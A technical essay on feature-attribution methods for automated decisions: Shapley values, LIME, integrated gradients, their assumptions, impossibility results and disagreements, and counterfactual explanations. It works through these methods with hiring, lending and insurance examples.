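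With the whole pool as the baseline, the calculation starts at the average score, 3.3. Experience adds 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 points, because the applicant's value is 1 and the pool's average is 0.5. The test adds 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 points. The career gap subtracts 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 points, which brings her score to 5. For a linear model with unrelated features, each feature's contribution is coefficient × (value − average value).

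The order of these steps doesn't change how much each feature contributes to the score, but it does change how much each contributes to the decision. The starting point for the decision is 0.225, the share of applicants who get an interview. The share is 0.45 among applicants with experience, 0.9 among those who also passed the test, and 0 among those who also have a career gap. If the gap came first, the chance would drop from 0.225 to 0, and no other feature could raise it. Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

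| Order | Experience | Test | Career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, test, gap | +0.225 | +0.45 | −0.9 |
| Experience, gap, test | +0.225 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Test, experience, gap | +0.45 | +0.225 | −0.9 |
| Test, gap, experience | 0 | +0.225 | −0.45 |
| Gap, experience, test | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Gap, test, experience | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Average | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.525 |

Starting from 0.225, the three averages add up to her result of 0.

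The usual formula gives the same answer without listing the orders. A set *S* of features is called a coalition, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary. With *n* features in all, the attribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what the feature adds to a coalition, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly that coalition comes before it.

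The two explanations of the rejected applicant look like this:

| What SHAP explains | Base | Experience | Test | Career gap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.3 | +1.5 | +2.0 | −1.8 | 5 |
| Decision | 0.225 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.525 | 0 |

On a chart sorted by size, the test would be the biggest factor in her score. In the decision, the career gap is three and a half times as big as either of the other two factors. Both rows are exact and use the same applicant, pool and method. An employer who listed only the factors that counted against her would name the gap either way, because it was the only one. But an employer who published the chart for the score would, like the coefficients, give her the false impression that the test mattered most.

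Supporters of Shapley values often point to a uniqueness proof. Shapley showed that his is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Members who contribute the same to every coalition get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- When two games are added together, each member's shares add up too.

Lundberg and Lee prove a similar result for explanations that are sums of feature effects. One of their conditions, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. LIME with its usual weights can violate their conditions, as it did when it predicted 0.15 for a result of 0.

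These are reasonable conditions for dividing a total fairly, and for a given *v*, only one division, the Shapley values, meets them. But the employer first has to choose whether *v* describes the score or the decision, and whose average to start from, and the conditions don't determine which choices are right.

Calculation is the other difficulty. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature and passes a million at 20, roughly where Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets around this with the same kind of regression as LIME, run on a sample of coalitions. Its weights depend on the size *k* of the coalition:

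weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

Here, C(*n*, *k*) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, so a sample of coalitions gives estimates. For tree models, a faster method called TreeSHAP calculates exact values in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. It would easily be fast enough for an ensemble like Rotterdam's.

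### From one applicant to the whole pool

To summarise a model, developers often average the size of each feature's attribution over many people, ignoring its sign. In the hiring pool, every applicant gets either +1.5 or −1.5 for experience and either +2 or −2 for the test. The career gap contributes −1.8 for the 10% who have one and +0.2 for the rest, so its average size is 0.36.

| Feature | Mean absolute attribution of the score | Share |
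|---|---|---|
| Test | 2.0 | 52% |
| Experience | 1.5 | 39% |
| Career gap | 0.36 | 9% |

So a feature that bars everyone who has it appears to account for about 9% of the model. Explaining decisions instead of scores leaves that share at 9%, with averages of 0.225 for experience, 0.225 for the test and 0.045 for the gap.

The figure is low because few applicants have career gaps, and three quarters of those who do would have been rejected anyway for lack of experience or a failed test. It reasonably describes what separates applicants in the pool, but it is a poor guide to whether a criterion excludes a minority, because the smaller the minority, the less its attributions affect the average. Comparing invitation rates, which are 0% for people with career gaps and 25% for everyone else, would reveal the problem.

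### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Neural networks allow a different approach, because developers can calculate their gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. But the gradient at an applicant's own values can miss an input that affects the score. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to €30,000 and is flat after that. For an applicant who earns €60,000, the gradient for income is zero, although income explains the whole difference between her score and that of a person with no income. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this problem with a tiny network and proposes integrated gradients as a solution.

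The method draws a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the case *x* and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual case. The integral is the average gradient for feature *i* along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in that feature. For the person who earns €60,000, the slope is positive on the first half of the path, so the method correctly credits income. The attributions always add up to F(*x*) − F(*x′*), a property called completeness. In practice, developers replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

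Integrated gradients can explain the hiring screen's score but not its decision. The decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. For the score, the method multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, so the effect of the choice of baseline is easy to see.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Experience | Test | Career gap |
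|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 3.3 | +1.5 | +2.0 | −1.8 |
| "No" on all three features | 0 | +3 | +4 | −2 |
| An applicant who was invited | 7 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each row adds up to 5. If the rejected applicant is compared with the invited one, the career gap is the only factor. That is the right answer if she wants to know why the other applicant got the interview and she didn't. If she is compared with the average applicant, her strengths also get credit.

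Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black picture for an image classifier. A black picture can plausibly represent the absence of an image, but a job applicant has no obvious equivalent. "No" on all three features describes a real kind of applicant, with two weaknesses and one strength. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and propose a checklist for researchers to report them. The same practice would help applicants, because they need to know the baseline to understand what their score is being compared with.

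Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a lender calculates how large a loan an applicant's income and collateral would each support, and lends the smaller amount. Her income supports €10,000 and her collateral €30,000, so she gets €10,000. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attribute the entire loan to income, because income is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to her actual values. Shapley values attribute €5,000 to each, because the loan would be zero if either amount were zero.

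Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective". It depends on what the borrower wants to know. If she wants to know how to get a bigger loan, the first answer is better, because more collateral wouldn't increase the amount. If she wants to know what made the loan possible, the second is better, because she needed both inputs to get it.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

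So far the features have been unrelated, which real features rarely are. When they are correlated, anyone who calculates Shapley values has to decide how to fill in the features outside a coalition. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole population, regardless of the features already fixed. Conditional Shapley values, which some researchers call observational, draw them only from people who share the fixed values. In symbols, with *f* for the model and *x* for the case:

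interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The difference is clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose the employer records experience twice, from the application form and from the CV, and the two entries always agree. The screen uses only the form entry. For the rejected applicant, experience as a whole is still worth +1.5 points.

The interventional version breaks the link between the two entries. Fixing the CV entry leaves the form entry free to vary, so the average score doesn't change and the form gets all 1.5 points. For the same model and person, the conditional version keeps the link, so fixing either entry also fixes the other. Whichever entry comes first in an order gets the full 1.5 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.75 points.

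Suppose a model multiplies one feature by 2 and another by 3, then adds the results. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a person has a value of 1 on each. The interventional attributions are 2 and 3. If the features follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions are 2.4 and 2.6. Weaker correlations produce a smaller shift.

Breaking correlations means running the model on impossible people, such as an applicant whose form and CV disagree or a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. This does no harm in the hiring screen, but a complex model wasn't trained on such people and may give them strange scores, which then affect everyone's explanation. Keeping correlations gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. It also requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for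 Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) treats as a substantial problem in its own right.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they reflect what each feature reveals about the outcome through its correlations.

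To illustrate the first position, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the amount by which the score changes when a feature is set to its average. The test does show that conditional values are the wrong tool for choosing which features to change, since they can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, and changing that feature can't lower the predicted risk.

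The case for conditional values comes from biology, where a biologist uses a model to learn which genes matter in the body. In one experiment, researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they assigned some credit to genes the model had left out.

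For someone who has been refused a loan, by contrast, interventional values are the better default explanation, because the lender's model decided her case regardless of what is true of people like her. Chen and colleagues also favour these values for most uses of explainable AI.

Conditional values can still help an investigator who suspects that a model depends indirectly on something it is not supposed to use. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict deaths within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a conditional attribution because it varied with the other features, and the attributions of those features shrank. The same calculation could show that a score carries information about a characteristic that developers left out, though it could not show that they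 intended this.

An applicant cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which version she has been given. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which in practice produces the interventional version. TreeSHAP can compute both versions, so a lender could switch between them without changing the model, and every applicant's explanation might change.

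### What the methods provably recover

These methods also have some guarantees. If a model is linear, each feature's interventional SHAP value equals its coefficient × (value − average value), even when the features are correlated. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's standard version for tables, without feature selection and with enough samples, gives weights proportional to a linear model's coefficients. Apart from sampling noise, it gives zero weight to features the model doesn't use.

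*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends the SHAP result to the curves of generalized additive models. If the model has no interactions between features, each feature's interventional attribution is the height of its curve at the person's value minus the curve's average height. This holds no matter how strongly the features are correlated.

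An outsider could use these results to reconstruct a secret scorecard. In the hiring screen, people with experience get +1.5 and people without it get −1.5, so the coefficient must be the difference, 3. For the career gap, the attributions are −1.8 and +0.2, so the coefficient is −2. With enough explanations of different people, the same subtraction would reproduce every curve of an additive model, up to a constant, but it would not reveal the threshold.

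This correspondence fails when features interact. In the explanation of the hiring decisions, experience contributes +0.15 for the rejected applicant but +0.36 for someone with the same experience, a passed test and no career gap. A single curve can no longer be recovered, because Shapley values include the effects of combinations in the numbers for individual features. Bordt and von Luxburg propose a version with separate terms for pairs, triples and larger groups. The hiring decision uses three features, so terms up to triples would reproduce it exactly. But the number of terms grows quickly as features are added, and a random forest that predicted income in one of their examples relied on combinations of many features.

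The guarantees are therefore strongest for models that people could understand without an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that common explanations of complex models can be uninformative unless the recipient also knows something about the model, for example that its decision trees are shallow. A company that wants its SHAP values to count as evidence would have to disclose such information too.

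## What can and cannot be inferred from a feature attribution

A person can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution even if the employer calculated it correctly. The rejected applicant from the hiring screen received an explanation that listed −0.525 for her career gap and +0.15 each for her experience and her test. She might correctly conclude that she didn't get an interview because of the gap. She might also conclude that her experience and test counted in her favor, which is harder to judge because the employer would have rejected her with or without them.

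### Faithfulness

The usual standard for post-hoc explanations is faithfulness to the model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) splits faithfulness into two properties. An explanation method is consistent if people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. It is sufficient if everyone whom an explanation describes gets the same decision, even those who received a different explanation. "You have a career gap" is a sufficient explanation for a rejection at a threshold of 6, because nobody with a gap gets an interview, but not at a threshold of 5, because some people with gaps do. Both properties depend on who applies, so a method can be more faithful for one pool of applicants than for another.

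A faithful explanation can still be useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the model's output, which would tell a rejected applicant that the model rejected her because it rejected her. An applicant also needs to know what she can infer from an explanation, and the obvious inferences from attributions are often wrong.

### Zero and positive attributions

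A feature can have an attribution of zero and still influence the decision. Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points for every €1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns €40,000. In a linear model, SHAP's value for income is the coefficient times the difference from the average, so an applicant who earns exactly €40,000 gets an attribution of 2 × (40 − 40) = 0, and income would come last if the lender ranked her features by the size of their attributions. Yet a raise of €5,000 would add 10 points to her score, which could easily be enough for the loan.

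Researchers make this mistake too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a cancer-trial analysis in which Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

Another tempting inference is that a positive attribution means more is better. Suppose a model scores experience, measured in decades, as

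f(x) = −(x − 1)²

The score is highest at ten years of experience and falls on either side, perhaps because people in mid-career did best in the employer's records. With a baseline of no experience, an applicant with 15 years gets

f(1.5) − f(0) = −0.25 − (−1) = +0.75

The slope at her position is −2 × (1.5 − 1) = −1, so more experience would lower her score. With 16 years, it would drop from −0.25 to −0.36. A different attribution method would not help, because the model has only one feature, and any method whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline must give that feature +0.75.

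A negative attribution doesn't mean that lowering the feature's value would raise the score. In a lender's model, an applicant who earns €30,000 might get −20 for income, but a raise would still improve her score. Most people would interpret this correctly, reading −20 as "your income is low" rather than "your income is harmful". But they have to know that she earns less than average and that the model gives higher scores for higher incomes.

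In all three cases the attribution is a correct comparison between the applicant and the baseline, but the reader has used it to predict what would happen if the applicant changed a little. In a linear model the coefficient connects the attribution to the effect of a small change, except for someone who is exactly average. In other models there may be no connection.

### A proof about guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove how severe this problem can be. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

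A small table can show the idea behind the proof. An applicant earns €30,000 and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. Three possible models use only income, and straight lines connect the scores shown. The baseline consists of two people, one earning €10,000 and the other €50,000.

| Model | €10,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 | €35,000 | €50,000 | Attribution of income |
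|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 40 | +20 |
| B | 20 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | +20 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | −20 |

Models A and B give her the same score and the same attribution, but a small raise helps her in A and hurts her in B. Each person with an income near hers gets the same score from A as from C, but the two models' attributions for her have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same is possible in general. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, a rich enough class of models contains one that has both, because its scores for people far from her can be set to produce that value.

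They frame the applicant's problem as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis is that the score rises with income near her, and the other is that it falls. She sees only the attribution and can use any rule she likes to turn it into an answer. Her specificity is the probability that she answers correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and her sensitivity is the same probability when the second is true, each taken for the model on which her rule does worst. The theorem is that

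specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin is right half the time whichever answer is true (0.5 + 0.5), while someone who always answers "falls" is right every time that is the true answer and never otherwise (0 + 1). So no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. The same holds if she asks whether income matters at all near her own value.

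The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range she is asking about. This is nearly always true of a feature like income. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with functions made of straight-line segments outside it. A standard type of neural network can do this, but linear models can't. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the hiring screen, whose features are all yes or no, or to ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in steps.

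The gradient is a much simpler method and does better on her question. At €30,000 it is positive in models A and C and negative in B, which is correct in all three cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes. It doesn't help with large ones. For example, the gradient in model A is positive, but a raise to €50,000 would lower her score to 40.

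### How the methods do on ordinary models

A guarantee about the worst model in a class does not establish what happens with typical models. No lender tries to train model B, and a rule that fails on unusual models may work well on models trained on real data.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often the sign of a feature attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope for a family of very simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the two disagree in between 25% and 50% of the curves. This is a high error rate for such simple models, but the sign is still right more often than not, so attributions do better on average than in the worst case.

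The other is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit approvals and one of wines, and three of them collections of images. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each and picked 20 test cases. For each case they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. Then they checked whether the attributions could have predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

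SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME, plain gradients and gradients averaged over nearby points sometimes did much better than chance, but not reliably. On image data, every method was near chance. The researchers suspect the difference arose because the models trained on tabular data were simpler.

These results are evidence against using SHAP to advise people on small changes. They are weaker evidence against SHAP in general, because both tasks concern the model's behaviour near the individual case, which SHAP was not designed to measure. When Chen and colleagues moved loan applicants' features all the way to their averages, the interventional SHAP ranking worked well, since that is the comparison it makes. The experiments also left out tree ensembles, which are among the most accurate models for tabular data.

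### Explanations that rule something out

Günther and colleagues start from a broader question, which is whether a local explanation gives its recipient any knowledge of the model that she didn't already have. (They have since given their paper the milder title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*)

One definition of an informative explanation starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible, such as every decision tree with at most three levels of questions. Her score rules out the models that would have given her a different score. The explanation then rules out those that would have given her the same score with a different explanation. It is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model, but informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the set before the explanation.

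They measure complexity with a quantity from learning theory called Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To calculate the complexity of a set of models *F*, one picks *n* people at random, assigns each a label σ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the model in *F* whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of that match over many repetitions. Suppose there are two people and the outputs lie between −1 and 1. A set that contains every possible function has a complexity of 1, because one of them fits any labels. The set of constant functions has a complexity of 0.5, because a constant can fit the labels only when both are the same. If an explanation leaves the complexity unchanged, the remaining models can fit arbitrary decisions about other people just as well as before, so the recipient has learned nothing substantial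 about how the model treats anyone else.

By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The proof changes a function in a tiny region around the applicant until its slope there has the required value, without changing anyone else's output. This works even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because a tiny wiggle can have any slope.

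Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP values depend on the model's outputs across the population. For a model with 20 features, SHAP gives 20 equations for more than a million unknown averages, one for each coalition of features. The values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who match the applicant exactly on at least one feature, such as income to the cent. A deep enough tree can give those people whatever outputs the attributions require without changing the decisions about anyone in a sample.

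The same is true of additive models whose curves can jump without limit, even though interventional SHAP values recover the curves of additive models exactly. Both results are correct because one explanation shows the income curve only at the applicant's own income. If the curve can jump anywhere, we cannot infer its height at €30,001 from its height at €30,000.

Some knowledge about the model changes these results. The paper's third type of explanation, called an anchor, is a rule such as "98% of people with a career gap and no degree get the same decision as you".

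| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |

A developer who can't promise a simple model can instead attach a guarantee to the explanation. It is locally stable if, for any two cases *x* and *y* within a distance *r* of the applicant,

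‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖

where *E* is the explanation and δ limits how fast it can change. Limited slopes are not enough on their own to make gradients informative, but with this guarantee they are.

One objection is that a local explanation is meant to explain a single decision, so it need not reveal anything about other people. Günther and colleagues reply that all the common methods calculate explanations from the model's outputs in other cases, so the explanations should narrow down what those outputs could be. The objection is partly right, because an uninformative attribution can still accurately compare the applicant with the baseline. But almost anything she might do with it depends on other cases. To improve her application, she needs to know how the model would score a slightly different one, and to complain of unequal treatment, she needs to know how it scored somebody else.

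The results for typical models are less clear than the table suggests. An ensemble of 200 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree with at most 1,200 levels. Because that depth has a known limit, SHAP counts as informative about the ensemble. But the proof needs a sample of at least 2 to the power of 1,200 people, so the result is of no practical use to an applicant. The set of all possible trees also includes many that no training method would produce from loan records, and a recipient who could rule those out might still learn something from SHAP. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can determine only whether an explanation reveals anything and can't yet measure how much.

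### Rankings that put an irrelevant feature first

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They define importance logically. A set of features is sufficient for an output if fixing those features at the person's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and changing it is never necessary to change the output.

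Suppose an insurer sets the yearly price of car insurance from two features, where the driver lives and whether the car has a tracking device.

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | €300 | €300 |
| No tracker | €600 | €200 |

Half of all drivers have a tracker, and half live in the city, whether or not they have a tracker, so the average price is €350. A driver with a tracker who lives in the country pays €300. Her tracker alone guarantees that price, so the tracker is relevant and her address is irrelevant.

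SHAP gives the opposite impression. If the tracker comes first, it lowers the expected price from €350 to €300, and her address then changes nothing. If her address comes first, it lowers the price to €250, and the tracker then raises it to €300. SHAP averages the two orders, so the tracker gets an attribution of 0 and her address gets −50. She would pay €100 less without the tracker and the same if she moved to the city, but from these attributions she would think that the tracker made no difference to her price and that living in the country saved her money.

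*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a four-feature decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the other ways Shapley values can mislead, including by assigning zero to relevant features. The values in these examples are exact, so the problems are not due to sampling error. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can change only gradually, so a smooth model does not guarantee a sensible ranking of features.

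A defender of SHAP can answer that it was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. The tracker's zero is an average of two real effects, since trackers make insurance cheaper for the average driver and more expensive for drivers in the country. Shapley's condition requires a zero only for a feature that never adds anything, and the address does affect the price for drivers without trackers.

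That answer is mathematically correct, but it implies that the number doesn't mean what most readers will think it means. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes earlier work that promoted Shapley values on the grounds that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. A driver would naturally take "the prediction" to mean her own price.

The price example depends on the sizes of the numbers, and complete reversals seem harder to produce in yes/no decisions. The two critics checked every yes/no function of four yes/no features and found none in which every relevant feature had a value of zero and every irrelevant feature had a nonzero value. Almost all the functions had milder cases, though, and so does the hiring screen. The gap alone guarantees the applicant's rejection, so her experience and test are irrelevant, yet each gets +0.15. SHAP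 still ranks the gap first, and the positive values for her strengths seem harmless.

The critics have also proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces *v*(*S*), the average output when the features in *S* are fixed. One possible replacement is 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. The tracker then correctly gets 1 and the address 0. However, the attributions no longer add up to a difference in euros, so the driver can't see from them how much her tracker costs her. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) surveys logic-based methods as an alternative to SHAP. These methods give guarantees, but they can require a lot of computation for large models.

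### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods may rank the features of the same case differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They interviewed data scientists, compared six explanation methods, and found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners had no principled way of choosing between them. Their measures of agreement include the share of top features that two explanations have in common, the share that also match in rank or sign, and the correlation between whole rankings.

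By these measures, two correct explanations can disagree. For the rejected applicant's score, LIME gives the coefficients, which are +3 for experience, +4 for the test and −2 for the gap. SHAP gives +1.5, +2 and −1.8. All the signs match, and both methods rank the test first. But LIME's top two features are the test and experience, while SHAP's are the test and the gap, so they agree on only 50% of the top two. LIME describes each feature's weight in the formula, while SHAP compares her with the average applicant, who is unlikely to have a gap.

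*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they penalise errors. Disagreement between them therefore suggests either that they measure different things or that the model is too complicated for a simple summary, and the rankings alone don't show which. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because two methods that cover the same neighbourhood can both miss how the model behaves outside it.

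A newer comparison has less dramatic results, but it is also less reliable. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. Both methods consistently ranked rice production, unusual rainfall and market prices near the top. The researchers also added small amounts of noise to the data and scored how stable each explanation was, with 1 meaning it did not change. SHAP was steadier than LIME on a random forest (0.90 against 0.70) but slightly less steady on a neural network (0.69 against 0.74).

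The dataset had only 253 records, and the researchers audited 30 of them. Their faithfulness test is also unusable as printed. It should give higher scores to explanations whose top features change the prediction when removed, but the formula gives the highest score when the prediction stays the same.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model to find out. The applicant with the career gap wants to know whether she would have got an interview without it. The employer can run her application again with the gap removed and see that her score rises from 5 to 7. This takes one extra calculation and requires no baseline or theory of fair division.

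Questions about a range of values take more work, but they can come with a guarantee. Suppose the model's output can't change by more than *L* for each unit of a feature, and an investigator wants to find out whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. She tries *n* random values in that range and reports an effect if she sees a large enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that she never raises a false alarm, and that she finds a real effect with a probability of

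1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries are enough to find the effect 92% of the time. The theorem about guessing still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients even when the limit *L* is known.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features at once, with the same values, the investigator needs roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can manage this with its own model, but an applicant usually can't run the model even once.

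The other option is to restrict the model so that ordinary inferences become valid. If a lender uses an additive model in which more income never lowers the score, an applicant can safely assume that a raise won't lower her score, whatever the sign of her income attribution. The lender has to tell her about the restriction, because she can't see it in the attribution.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose making providers responsible for including a card with each explanation. The card would state in ordinary language which conclusions the explanation supports and how far the case can change before they stop holding. For SHAP, the provider would show how stable the attributions are and whether they are connected to the prediction at all, since they may not be if the features interact strongly. Some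 applicants would learn from the card that they can't conclude anything useful from their attributions.

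## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and contestation

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. For example, the employer could rerun the rejected applicant's case without her career gap and report that, without the gap, she would have got an interview. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies provide such explanations for all automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

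They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the score was *p* because certain features had certain values, and if those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same, the score would have been *p′*. Ideally, the explanation changes those values as little as possible. They take this idea from philosophers who analyse "what if" statements by imagining the closest possible world in which something is different.

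A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so a company can provide one without publishing its model. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A counterfactual that serves one of these aims may be useless for the others.

### Finding the closest change

When developers train a model, they hold the data fixed and adjust the weights until the outputs fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data:

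min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the real case, *x′* the altered one, *f* the model and *y′* the output the person wanted. The first term penalises the difference between *f*(*x′*) and *y′*, and the second penalises the distance between *x′* and *x*. In practice, the computer repeats the search with a larger λ each time until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*.

Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

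d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it puts differences in euros and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

The choice of distance can completely change the explanation. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. They then asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. For one black student with a low prediction, three measures of distance gave these answers:

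| | Earlier grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Plain differences, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Without scaling, a change of one grade point counts the same as a change of one exam point, so the search mostly alters the grades. For two other students, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

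Scaling removes such absurdities, but it can't determine which change would be easier for a particular person. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, and another whose data make it $10,000. Suppose a borrower would qualify at either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would advise her to stay in her job another year, because it counts $8,000 as 1.6 years. The second would advise her to earn more, because it counts $8,000 as only 0.8 years.

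A decision usually has many correct counterfactuals. The hiring screen is unusual because it invites only one kind of applicant, so each rejected applicant has exactly one. An applicant who passed the test but has a career gap and no experience scores 2. If the employer lowered the threshold to 4, she would be invited if she either had experience, which would raise her score to 5, or had no gap, which would raise it to 4. With 20 yes/no features, each applicant has more than a million altered versions, and every version that crosses the threshold provides a true counterfactual.

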